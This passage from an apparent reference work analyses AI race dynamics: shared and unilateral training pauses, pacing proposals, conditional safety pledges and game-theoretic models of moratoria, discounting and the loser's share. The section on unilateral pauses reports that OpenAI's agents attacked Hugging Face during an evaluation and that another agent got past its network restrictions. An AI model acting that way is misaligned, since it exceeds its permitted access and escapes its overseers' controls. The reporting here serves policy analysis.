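A shared halt in training can delay developers by less than its own length if they keep adding chips during it. Suppose two developers have equal computing power that doubles every year, and their rate of progress is proportional to it. Without a halt, the leader would finish in 12 months and the follower in 15. If both stop training completely for the first six months, the leader finishes in month 15.3 and the follower in month 17.8. The leader loses only 3.3 months because it resumes with 41% more computing power, and the gap shrinks from 3 months to 2.5. If one developer bought chips faster than the other during the halt, the gap would change more.

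After Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Pausing only releases would protect customers for a while, but it would not address dangers that arise during development, which are the dangers in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It could also help a leader widen its lead by using its unreleased models to speed up its research. When the pause ended, every company's accumulated progress would reach the market at once.

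### From the six-month letter to the pacing proposals

The best-known proposal for a common delay came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Roussel and colleagues note that more than 30,000 people signed it. Of the four designs, this was a halt above a threshold. OpenAI, which had built GPT-4, would have stopped, while laboratories with weaker systems could have worked up to the same level. The leader would therefore have given up much more than its rivals.

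No major developer paused. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models are worth studying, so the same six months would now improve safety more. The institute's next appeal, in October 2025, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely. Since that halt has no end date, everyone behind the leader would have time to reach the threshold.

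In February 2026, Anthropic removed a unilateral promise from its policy for scaling up its models. The promise was to pause development or delay deployment if safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Qi quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going. By June, Anthropic had offered to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed this as a promise the company would never have to keep, since one rival would always refuse.

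The term "pacing" became popular with *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter of July 2026 that Amodei links to in his September essay. Amodei stresses that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and proposes three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators employee-like access to its work. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which will need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These commitments don't slow development directly, but evaluators could later check whether rivals keep to an agreed pace.

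### Pauses that developers carried out alone

The pauses that developers carried out in 2026 were unilateral. OpenAI stopped some training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. After another agent got past its network restrictions on 20 September, the company said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

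Anthropic's longer delay became public in the autumn. For its next model, the company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

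The November essay also introduced a waiting period for AI systems that help build their successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that Freedom Bunker says a qualified agency could extend.

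A wait of this kind costs less than its length suggests, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research m times as fast, a wait of T days costs

$$T\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

days of progress. This formula is a simplification made here and does not come from the proposal. If each new model speeds up research by 20%, a 14-day wait costs about 2.3 days and a 90-day wait costs 15. If each new model doubles the speed, the costs are 7 and 45 days. The brake is therefore strongest when self-improvement is fastest, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

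Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a 14-day wait is far too short. In a case he calls optimistic, self-improvement takes six more generations of models to become critical. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days but, at a 20% speed-up per generation, would set progress back only about 14 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would set it back 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait slows only Anthropic, whereas under a common rule each laboratory would wait after its own new model, so the order of the laboratories would stay the same.

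### Did a pause change anyone's position?

The most direct evidence that a delay weakened a developer's position comes from the developer itself. In October 2026, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. This is plausible, but it is a company's estimate of its own sacrifice. It also concerns an earlier delay in release, so it doesn't show what will be lost through the autumn delay in pretraining.

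Google kept releasing models during that later delay. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. This doesn't show that Anthropic fell behind because of its pause. A model whose pretraining begins in January would not have been ready in November anyway, and Anthropic released its own models in September and November.

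The stock market's reaction is hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in its prospectus in October and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

Outsiders also can't check how long the delay was because, as Tech Trenches notes, Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the new one. No one seems to have publicly measured how far OpenAI's pauses set it back against rivals either. The events of 2026 therefore show that companies will delay some work while rivals continue, but there is almost no measure of how much ground a company loses from a delay of a given length.

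### Why a pledge should depend on the rival's

Qi argues that voluntary commitments can delay release if firms can make them binding. In Qi's model, both firms first announce an earliest release date and then play the release game. If both commit to 2.40, the date a single firm would choose, each gets a payoff of 0.358, compared with an expected payoff of 0.286 under preemption.

But Qi overlooks a way to profit at the announcement stage. If the rival has bound itself to release at 2.40, a firm that makes no pledge can release just before that date and collect 60% of the market, which is worth 0.429. Each firm would therefore prefer that only the other commit. A pledge that takes effect only if the rival makes the same one solves this problem, because refusing then leads to the ordinary race and 0.286, while signing leads to 0.358. Making an unconditional pledge enforceable doesn't solve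 it, since the problem arises before anyone has signed.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add conditional pledges of this kind to the short race. Before each race, two developers can agree to play SAFE throughout. The agreement stands only if both accept, and a developer that refuses can be unsafe without punishment. There are five strategies:

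- Two kinds of developer sign and keep their word. One also punishes a partner that breaks the agreement, while the other leaves punishment to others. Both play UNSAFE against a rival that refuses.
- One kind never signs but is always safe.
- One kind never signs and is always unsafe. Han and colleagues call this "honest" unsafe behaviour.
- The last kind signs and then plays UNSAFE anyway.

Conditional pledges work because a signer never races slowly against a developer that has refused. It gets half the prize after W rounds when it meets another signer, and it ties with honest unsafe developers at their speed. Leaving out market income and the small cost of making an agreement, signing therefore spreads at the expense of honest unsafe behaviour when

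$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s}$$

For s = 1.5, the threshold is a setback risk of 0.33, compared with 0.78 for developers that are always safe. The threshold formula, derived here from the payoffs, is the same as the condition for safety to be better for the group, so honest refusal no longer creates a dilemma zone. If payoffs are counted as totals instead of averages per round, signing wins at any risk above zero.

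Developers that sign the agreement and then cheat are a greater problem. If a punisher cuts the cheater's speed by a full step while losing 0.3 itself, the cheater moves half a step per round and the punisher 0.7. The punisher makes up the ground it lost in the first round and leads from the fourth round on. If punishment slows both by a full step, the cheater eventually takes the prize, and cheaters appear in the simulations when punishment is this inefficient. If an outside institution does the punishing, the careful developer loses no speed, but weaker sanctions still bring less safety in the dilemma zone.

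The result therefore holds only if both sides can see the pledges before the race starts, violations show up within a round, and sanctions are strong enough to reverse the lead. The simulations also match developers only in pairs. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results in larger groups, but if one developer in a race of five refused to sign, all the signers would be freed from restraint. Anthropic's offer in June had this weakness. The finding that voluntary agreements avoid over-regulating low-risk races also depends on counting payoffs per round.

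### What a moratorium needs

Punishment plays no part in the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which two states each race towards superintelligence or pause. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both choose the same, A the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything), σ the technological uncertainty and ε the 15% risk of disaster if a racing state wins. If the other side pauses, a state prefers to pause when

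$$C>\frac{A}{\varepsilon}\left(1-e^{-\varepsilon/\sigma}\right)(1-P)-1$$

where C is how bad a disaster is, in multiples of the value of a safe win. The term 1 − P is the chance of losing, which racing can reduce. A state that is far ahead has little to gain from racing, and a state that is far behind has a lot.

The table gives the minimum value of C for each decision, at the paper's lower uncertainty of 0.1. Most of these figures follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

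| State's chance of winning if both choose the same | Pauses if the rival pauses (winner takes all) | Pauses if the rival pauses (loser keeps 30%) | Pauses even if the rival races (winner takes all) | Pauses even if the rival races (loser keeps 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | any C | any C | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable if C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Trust" because each state would pause if it were confident that the other would. A 90–10 split has no Trust range, only a "Subversion" range, in which the leader pauses while the laggard races.

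A lopsided moratorium can therefore hold only if the laggard's condition is met, which depends on how the pause is designed. The model assumes that a mutual pause preserves the leader's advantage, as a halt to all work does, so a laggard with a 10% chance gains little by stopping. If the pause instead let the laggard catch up somewhat, the formulas imply that at C = 2 it would stop once its chance rose from 10% to about 18%. The leader would then expect 0.82 of a safe win, compared with 0.57 if it paused while the laggard raced. Both would gain, although neither a complete halt nor equal tests would persuade the laggard to join. Its participation could therefore require letting it close part of the gap.

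The model leaves out time, so it can't show how long a pause would last. Roussel and colleagues expect that, in a version with time, pausing would make sense until the gains from more safety fell below the gains from moving first. Their case that conditions are becoming more favourable also rests on perceptions of risk, which they infer from expert statements, government actions and polls. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that problems of trust and verification could prevent a moratorium even where the costs of a disaster are high enough to favour one.

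Fudenberg and Koh's detection lag is part of that problem, and embedded evaluators could shorten the lag. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, an AI safety non-profit. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator without that access may be able to confirm that a training run has stopped, but would find it harder to confirm that no other run has started.

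## How impatience and the length of the race change the price of delay

When all rivals pause together, each loses only by waiting. In the small game, a six-month common delay reduced a developer's payoff of 50 by 2.4 at a discount rate of 10% a year, and would reduce it by 4.8 at 20%. In several of the models, however, impatience does not make delay more harmful, and in one of them a patient developer has the stronger reason to rush.

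### Where the discount rate enters

In Qi's release game, a firm earns nothing until it releases its product, so a delay postpones all of its revenue. A firm without rivals releases its product when the proportional gain in quality from waiting has fallen to the discount rate, r. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 brings the release date forward from 2.40 to 1.79. With a rival and a first-mover share of 60%, the same increase brings the leader's release date forward from 0.72 to 0.57.

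Patience doesn't remove the pressure to preempt, though. If firms didn't discount the future at all, a firm without rivals would keep improving its product forever, but the leader in a two-firm race would still release at about 1.10. Its product would then have a quality of 0.67, and 60% of that is worth as much as 40% of a perfect product. Even unlimited patience therefore adds less than 0.4 to the leader's development time.

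The discount rate cancels from Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule because a firm's profits continue after it stops. Let π be a firm's yearly profit, π′ the speed at which its own progress raises that profit, and λ the hazard. If the rival has stopped, stopping too is worth π/r. Continuing for a short time dt and then stopping changes this value by

$$\pi\,dt+\bigl(1-(r+\lambda)\,dt\bigr)\frac{\pi+\pi'\,dt}{r}-\frac{\pi}{r}=\frac{\pi}{r}\left(\frac{\pi'}{\pi}-\lambda\right)dt$$

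Over a short interval dt, the firm earns π dt by continuing and loses a fraction r dt of a future worth π/r, which is also π dt. The gain and loss cancel, so impatience changes how much is at stake but not when the firm stops.

The two models are ends of one scale. Suppose a firm that waits earns a fraction φ of what it would earn by releasing now. The same calculation, which is in neither paper, shows that it gains by waiting as long as

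$$\frac{\pi'}{\pi}>\lambda+(1-\varphi)\,r$$

With φ = 0 and no hazard, this is Qi's rule, and with φ = 1 it is Fudenberg and Koh's. An AI developer that keeps selling its current model while it tests the next one falls between the two. If the old model brings in 90% of what the new one would, a developer with a discount rate of 10% loses as much by waiting as a start-up with no product on the market would lose at a discount rate of 1%.

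### Patience when rivals respond late

The discount rate matters again in Fudenberg and Koh's model when firms learn late that a rival has stopped, because the firm that stops first is worse off immediately and benefits only later. In their simplified race, endless racing is an equilibrium once the average detection lag exceeds 15 years at a 10% discount rate, or 7.5 years at a 20% rate.

Once detection is fast, however, the discount rate r hardly affects how long the standoff lasts between two firms that each want to stop second. Doubling r roughly halves both what a firm gains by outlasting its rival and what the two firms lose by racing in the meantime.

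In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again. If racing makes the hazard grow, more patient firms have more reason to keep pace with safety research, because the hazard is worst late in the race and impatient firms give it little weight. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this in an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race from the safety threshold the same value as the actual hazard does.

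The table uses the earlier case of 10% joint profit growth and safety research at half the firms' top speed, where pacing needs an effective hazard of at least 5% a year. In the second column, the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point for each year of racing. In the third column, the hazard is a constant 10% during a race, firms' new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, and a firm's own progress adds 30% a year to its profit while its rival's progress subtracts 20%. The figures follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

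| Discount rate | Effective hazard when the risk grows | Longest hidden period at which pacing survives (constant hazard) |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7.3% | 7.7 years |
| 20% | 5.3% | 4.1 years |
| 30% | 3.7% | 2.6 years |

Firms with a 30% discount rate would therefore race in the growing-risk case, while firms at 12% or 20% could keep to the safe pace. With a constant hazard and no hidden period, the discount rate doesn't affect whether pacing is possible. It matters in the third column only because a firm that breaks away benefits from its lead before its rival responds.

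In Choi and colleagues' testing model, by contrast, more patient firms have a stronger incentive to race, because a firm that deploys an untested system expects to lose money in the first period and gain market share in the second. In the earlier example with similar systems, a firm accepts an expected loss of 10 now for a later gain worth 12. If it valued the second period 20% less, the gain would be worth 9.6, and it would no longer want to deploy while its rival waited. Both firms waiting would become an equilibrium, although both deploying would remain one.

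Two other models have no explicit discount rate. Tan's result holds for any degree of patience. Han and colleagues' payoffs per round reward finishing early, which for a single prize is equivalent to a discount rate of

$$r=\frac{\ln s}{L\,(1-1/s)}$$

where s is the speed ratio and L the length of the careful race in years. For s = 1.5 the implied rate is about 41% a year if the race takes three years, and about 122% if it takes one.

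### Restraint between rivals that meet again

Qi's equations don't support the paper's claim that voluntary pledges are easier to sustain when firms are more patient, if the firms pledge to release on the date a single firm would choose. With a first-mover share of 60%, the pledges raise each firm's payoff by 25% at r = 0.1 and by the same percentage at r = 0.2, from 0.233 to 0.291. Patience would help if the firms expected to compete again and could punish a broken pledge, but in Qi's model they release only once.

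In a repeated game, patience is what makes restraint possible. Suppose two developers choose in every round whether to hold back or race, and each round pays

- T to a developer that races while its rival holds back (the temptation),
- R to each if both hold back (the reward),
- P to each if both race (the punishment).

Suppose also that both hold back until one of them races, after which both race forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let w be the weight a developer puts on the next round relative to the present one. Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − w). Racing once is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + wP/(1 − w). Restraint therefore holds if

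$$w\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the weight on the future must be at least 0.5.

Ordinary impatience hardly affects whether this condition holds. If a round lasts three months and the discount rate is 10% a year, w is about 0.975. The discount rate would have to exceed 277% a year to break the agreement by itself.

A race that may end soon threatens the agreement much more than impatience does. If each round has a 20% chance of being the last, w falls to 0.78, which is still high enough to sustain the agreement. At 60%, w falls to 0.39, and each developer gains by racing at once. The agreement fails when this chance exceeds about 49%. Even a very patient developer then has no reason to hold back, because it expects few future rounds in which its rival could punish it.

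The length of a round also matters, since it is the time a rival needs to notice and respond. Suppose the race has a 20% chance of ending in each quarter, but the developers can check on each other only once a year. The race then has a 41% chance of lasting the year, and discounting lowers w to 0.37. These developers would race, though they would hold back if inspections were quarterly.

If rivals respond instantly, a firm that abandons pacing never gets to race alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that, when the hazard is low enough for the threat of racing to be credible, two firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger if and only if each does at least as well under pacing as when both race.

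### RAND's repeated game

In a race to AGI, unlike in the textbook game, developers receive the main prize when the game ends. Abraham and colleagues include this in the repeated version of their RAND model. In each round, two countries each choose the baseline or the accelerated pace. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and they collect interim returns from ordinary AI. With probability 1 − p, it arrives, the game ends, and they get the payoffs of the one-shot game, including the shared harm c if either accelerated.

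Let C be the interim return when both take the baseline, D when both accelerate, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. Writing G for the expected gain from accelerating alone if AGI arrives, (½ − x)(A − B) in the one-shot game, their condition for a grim trigger to hold simplifies to

$$\frac{p}{1-p}(C-D)+c\ >\ (1-p)\,G+p\,(F-D)$$

The probability p plays the role of w, and the model has no separate discount rate for interim returns. But a fall in p weakens restraint in two ways. The countries expect fewer rounds of returns from restraint, and a country that accelerates now is more likely to win the prize before its rival can respond.

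In the earlier example, the gain G is 16. If the shared harm is 5, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. We assume interim returns of 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual acceleration and 5 for accelerating alone. These are illustrative numbers, not RAND's.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Holding back as long as the rival does | Accelerating now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72.0 | 65.4 |
| 60% | 62.0 | 66.9 |

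Restraint holds if the chance of AGI arriving is below about 37% a round, meaning the countries expect the race to last more than about 2.7 rounds. If each country had to choose one pace and keep it, restraint would fail here no matter how distant AGI was, because accelerating against a country that never responds gives a higher payoff both before AGI arrives and when it does.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is stable for a large enough p if mutual restraint brings higher interim returns than mutual acceleration. That condition may not hold. Their C and D stand for returns on ordinary AI products, and accelerating might well raise those returns for both countries. The long wait for AGI would then favour acceleration.

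They also assume that p stays the same, although they note that accumulated research could make AGI more likely over time. If p does rise, countries may be able to foresee when restraint will fail. In the textbook case, both sides know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other after that round, so both race in it. Nothing they do in the round before can change this, so they race there too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. This would also happen in the example if both countries knew that from a certain date the chance of AGI would stay at 60%. A shared and confident forecast of AGI's arrival could therefore end restraint long before the forecast date.

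Uncertainty about the date can prevent this unravelling. A shared harm c greater than G can also prevent it, because mutual restraint is then stable even in the one-shot game.

### A fixed distance and a fixed clock

How much a delay hurts also depends on whether the race ends when someone has covered a fixed distance, as in Han and colleagues' 2020 model, or when time runs out, as in the laboratory version.

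Suppose two equal developers each move one step a month. The race ends either when somebody has taken 24 steps or after 24 months. As before, each developer gets 50 for a tie, 80 for first place and 20 for second. Each receives its payoff on finishing or when the clock stops, discounted at 10% a year. One developer's payoffs from a six-month delay are as follows.

| | 24 steps | 24 months |
|---|---|---|
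| Nobody waits | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| Both wait | 38.9 | 40.9 |
| Only this developer waits | 15.6 | 16.4 |

A racer that delays alone loses nearly the same amount in both races, because almost all of the loss comes from losing first place. If both delay equally, the loss is 2 over a fixed distance. Under a fixed clock there is no loss, since the prize still arrives on the same date and the two are still tied.

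The benefit of both developers slowing down also depends on whether the race ends after a set number of steps or at a set time. In a 24-step race, two developers that both rush at one and a half steps a month finish in 16 months. If both move carefully, the race lasts eight months longer, which gives safety research, regulators and everybody else more time. If the race ends at a set time, moving carefully may make their systems safer, but it doesn't lengthen the race.

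RAND's repeated game also includes timing, since AGI has a 1 − p chance of arriving in any round. A country that accelerates improves its chance of being first but doesn't change when AGI is likely to arrive. If acceleration brought AGI closer, mutual acceleration would also cut short the interim returns, which the countries might see as a drawback or, if they were eager for the prize, as a benefit.

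Actual races probably combine a length that depends on how fast developers work with a fixed deadline. Developers can bring AGI closer by working faster, but a rival outside an agreement sets a deadline for those inside it. If the outsider will finish in 17 months whatever the members do, the members can't extend the race by slowing down.

Losing one's place matters less in a longer race because the prize is further away. Falling from a tie to second place means losing 30 at the finish. Discounted at 10%, that loss is worth 24.6 today if the finish is two years away, 11.0 at ten years and 4.1 at twenty. Revenue lost from products already on the market doesn't shrink in this way, so in a long enough race it becomes the larger part of the price of delay, as in Han and colleagues' long race. Believing that AGI is near raises the price of a unilateral delay, even if the technology hasn't changed.

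### Impatience caused by risk

According to Tan, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that people become more impatient as existential risk rises, and so invest less in reducing it. Tan sees this as a second reason why greater danger might not slow a race, the first being that the shared harm cancels out.

The hazard of a catastrophe caused by others adds to a firm's discount rate if the firm can't influence it. In Qi's game, a hazard of 10% a year would bring releases forward as much as doubling the discount rate from 10% to 20%. A firm that fears such a catastrophe therefore releases its product earlier, when it is worse.

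An investment that lowers the hazard itself is different. Suppose a developer earns 10 a year until a disaster ends its income, discounts at 5%, and can permanently halve a constant hazard. The table shows what it would pay for that (this calculation is not from either paper).

| Hazard per year | Value of the income | Value with the hazard halved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 143 | 167 | 24 |
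| 7% | 83 | 118 | 34 |
| 40% | 22 | 40 | 18 |

At low levels of risk, a greater danger makes the developer willing to give up more for safety. The gain from safety peaks when the hazard is about 1.4 times the discount rate, or 7% here, and then falls because the developer doesn't expect to be around long enough to benefit. So Growiec and Prettner's effect, as Tan describes it, should dominate when the risk is very high or when the investor can do little about it, as when a laboratory stops alone while its rivals keep racing. If all the laboratories slowed down together, each would know that its restraint lowered the hazard, and the same danger would be a reason to wait.

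### A company's discount rate and society's

Qi assumes that the firms and the social planner discount at the same rate. A company has to satisfy investors who could put their money elsewhere, while a government may give more weight to people who will live decades from now, so there is a case for giving the planner a lower rate.

In Qi's example with a weight of 1 on harm to the public, lowering only the planner's discount rate from 10% to 2% delays the planner's release from 2.64 to 4.00, while a firm without rivals still releases at 2.40. Most of the new gap comes from the firm's greater impatience, since a firm that ignored the harm but discounted at 2% would release at 3.93.

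The difference between the firm's and the planner's rates also affects the choice of policy. When the rates were equal, a tax of twice the harm made a firm without rivals release on the planner's date. When they differ, the firm still releases at 2.64 under that tax, because the tax doesn't change how the firm values time. A minimum standard works regardless of the firm's patience, but the regulator would have to set it at a quality of 0.98 instead of 0.93.

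Competition still reduces social value far more than impatience does in this example. At the planner's 2% discount rate, two releases at 4.00 are worth 0.91 to society, and two at 2.40 are worth 0.85. If one firm releases at 0.72 to get ahead and the other follows at 2.40, the value is 0.44. Persuading investors to be patient would recover some of the lost value, but most of the loss depends on what a firm receives when its rival releases first.

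## What second place is worth

In some of these models a late developer earns nothing, in others it gets a fixed share of the market, and in others it earns an income that shrinks as the gap to the leader grows.

In Han and colleagues' race, a careful developer gets none of the prize if an unsafe rival finishes first. If a setback then ruins the rival, the prize disappears and the careful developer still gets nothing. In Tan's model, the follower can receive a share of the winner's gains, but Tan expects that share to be about zero for AGI.

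In Qi's model, the follower gets the same share of the market whether it releases a day late or two years late. In Choi and colleagues' model, the latecomer gets the smaller share if its rival's system proved safe, and the whole market if the rival had to withdraw and the latecomer's own system passes the test and works.

In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own business and also competes for a prize. In the main example the prize is worth three times that business, so the winner ends up with four times as much as a loser. A lab's chance of winning falls with each month it lags. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize, and a firm that falls behind loses market share gradually.

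### The price of one more month

In the small game, first place is worth 80, second place 20 and a tie 50. The table compares two assumptions about how lag affects who comes first. In the middle column, any lag puts the developer second. In the last column, each month of lag multiplies the developer's odds of coming first by about 0.93, the rate in Gan's main example. Both columns were calculated for this reference and leave out discounting.

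| Time behind the rival | Payoff if any lag loses first place | Expected payoff if the odds fall gradually |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 1 month | 20 | 48.9 |
| 6 months | 20 | 43.4 |
| 1 year | 20 | 37.3 |
| 2 years | 20 | 28.5 |

If any delay forfeits first place, the developer loses 30 on the first day and nothing more for the rest of the year, so cutting a safety test from six months to one would save it nothing. If the odds of finishing first fall gradually with delay, the same cut saves about 5.5. Whether faster safety testing relieves competitive pressure therefore depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

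Gan assumes that three racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and picks the rate that makes this an equilibrium, 0.075 a month, rather than measuring it. Fudenberg and Koh's market-share example has a similar sensitivity of 1 a year, or 0.083 a month. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since Fudenberg and Koh chose their value for illustration.

Gan also varies how much a one-month lead matters. The "takeoff period" in the table is the time between a model that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

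| Value of a month's lead | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the main example | 29 months | 49% |
| Main example | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the main example | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations, so the direction of the effect is easier to trust than its size. A common rule on research would stretch the period to 69 months. Without one, the labs go faster even when the lead is worth nothing, because each lab bears only a third of the danger it adds.

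### A share for the loser in the short race

Han and colleagues' short race becomes much safer if the loser gets part of the prize. Suppose the careful loser receives a fraction q of it on finishing and the winner keeps 1 − q. This extension is this reference's own. As before, market income is small enough to leave out, and payoffs are per round, in multiples of B/W:

- A careful developer gets ½ against a careful rival and q against an unsafe one.
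- An unsafe developer gets (1 − p_r)s(1 − q) against a careful rival and (1 − p_r)s/2 against an unsafe one.

Adding up each strategy's two payoffs shows that imitation favours safety when

$$\tfrac12+q>(1-p_r)\,s\left(\tfrac32-q\right)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_r>1-\frac{0.5+q}{s\,(1.5-q)}$$

With q = 0 this is the original threshold, 1 − 1/(3s). The table uses s = 1.5.

| Loser's share q | Imitation favours safety above | Care is the best reply even to an unsafe rival above | Imitation favours safety above, counting total payoffs |
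|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | never | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

Sharing the prize does not change what two developers earn together, so safety is still better for the group when the setback risk is above 0.33. The dilemma zone lies between 0.33 and the value in the second column. It shrinks as q rises and disappears when the loser gets half the prize, whatever the speed ratio.

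The third column shows why giving the loser nothing is so harmful. A careful developer facing an unsafe rival then gets none of the prize, and even a 1% chance of half of it is better, so it is always an equilibrium for both developers to be unsafe. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, this stops being an equilibrium once the setback risk exceeds 0.67.

Giving the loser a quarter share lowers the threshold more than almost eliminating the careful developer's delay does. Cutting the delay from 33 rounds in a hundred to one lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.67, while a quarter share with the original delay lowers it to 0.60. Doing both lowers it to 0.41, so speeding up safety work has a larger effect when the loser gets something.

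The loser could also gain from the winner's failure. If a careful developer inherited the whole prize whenever a setback ruined its unsafe rival, the threshold would fall from 0.78 to 0.54 with no sharing. This assumption makes sense for a faulty product whose customers move to a competitor, but not for a disaster that ruins both developers.

A shared disaster also weakens the effect of a loser's share, because the careful rival then has something to lose. When that share is a quarter of the prize, the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.69 if the winner's disaster destroys it too.

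### Where a loser's share could come from

A winner could license its system to the loser, which would then keep whatever its own customers paid above the licence fee. But a winner grants a licence only if it earns more that way, so it has a strong incentive to set a high fee that leaves the loser a small margin.

Imitation gives the loser a share by ending the lead. Suppose a market pays the same amount every year, the leader has it to itself for d years, and the two firms then split it evenly. The loser's share of the total value is

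$$q=\tfrac12\,e^{-rd}$$

At a discount rate of 10%, the loser gets 0.45 if the winner leads by one year and 0.30 if the lead is five years. In the short race, the corresponding thresholds are 0.39 and 0.55. Leads of a few months would hardly matter if products lasted forever. But if each generation of models lost half its market value every year, a one-year lead would leave the loser only 0.23, and the threshold would be 0.62.

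Open-weight models make imitation faster, since anyone can download and run them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when developers should hold models back, gives the example of R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. The release shortened whatever advantage an American laboratory could have gained by withholding a similar model. But a free model mostly lowers the leader's income and does not necessarily earn money for its developer. The incentive to rush still weakens, because the formula depends on the loser's share of the total.

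In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and there would be no race. Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of this: they come with a lag, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too.

A windfall clause would transfer part of the winner's gains directly. Suppose the three labs in Gan's main example agreed beforehand to divide half of the prize equally. The winner would then get twice as much as a loser instead of four times as much. Gan's equations imply that this would slow the race exactly as much as halving the value of a month's lead, so the takeoff period would lengthen from 18 months to 29. Tan's sharing rule requires a share close to one half when the disaster is large.

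The market may have room for several firms, because even a developer with a very good model can't serve everyone if it lacks chips. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model because demand exceeded its computing power. The customers it turned away could go to its competitors.

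But a market with room for several firms also attracts more racers. In Gan's model, two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four or more put in 95%, the most the model allows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. A policy that raised the loser's share by bringing in new competitors could therefore make the race faster overall.

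### What a generous share costs

A loser's share reduces the reward for effort along with the reward for haste. In a simple contest of the kind the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, each of two developers spends money, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is B and the loser receives qB, each spends

$$\frac{(1-2q)\,B}{4}$$

When two competitors race for a prize of 100, each spends 25 if the loser gets nothing, 12.5 if the loser gets a quarter of the prize, and nothing if the loser gets half. Society loses from this lower spending if the money would have produced a useful and fairly safe product, but gains if most of it would have gone to racing.

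Treating losers harshly can also reduce effort. Fudenberg and Koh note that in a steep contest, a firm that has fallen behind gains hardly any market share by advancing a little. Under their formula, an extra month of progress gives a firm one year behind 1.6 percentage points of the market if the share sensitivity is 1, but only 0.3 points if it is 5.

A high share for the loser also encourages firms to let someone else take the risk. In Tan's model, each developer wants the other to deploy first once the follower's share is high enough. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms wait to learn from a rival's deployment when the latecomer keeps nearly half of the market.

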